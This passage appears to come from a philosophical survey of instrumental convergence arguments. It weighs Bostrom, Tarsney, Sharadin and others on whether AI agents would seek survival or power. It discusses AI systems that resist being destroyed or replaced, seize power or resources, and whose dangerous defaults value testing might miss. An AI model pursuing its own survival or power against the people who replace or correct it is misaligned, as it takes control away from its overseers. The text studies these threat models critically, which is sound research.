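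This objection also applies to Tarsney's random agent, if one uses it to make forecasts about real systems. Tarsney says he has given no argument for regarding the goals of actual AI systems as random. But the objection mostly doesn't affect Proposition 2, which holds for every utility function except an indifferent one and so doesn't depend on counting reshuffled values. The proposition's main limitation is that agents can rarely make all-round gains with little sacrifice or risk.

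In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin finds a different gap in Bostrom's argument, which needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. He argues that the two accounts he considers, one based on probability and one on fit, both undermine the argument's frightening conclusions.

Stronger predictions need stronger assumptions. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest adding assumptions about the environment. If people constantly destroy AI systems, replace them with better models and frustrate most of their goals, then a desire for survival or power is more likely to lead to catastrophe. Thorstad wants assumptions about how the agents learn and what they learn from. For an agent with several utility functions, these assumptions would have to cover how it picks between options as well as what it values. Two systems could learn the same utility functions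 but opposite defaults, and testing their values would not show which one will take the resources.
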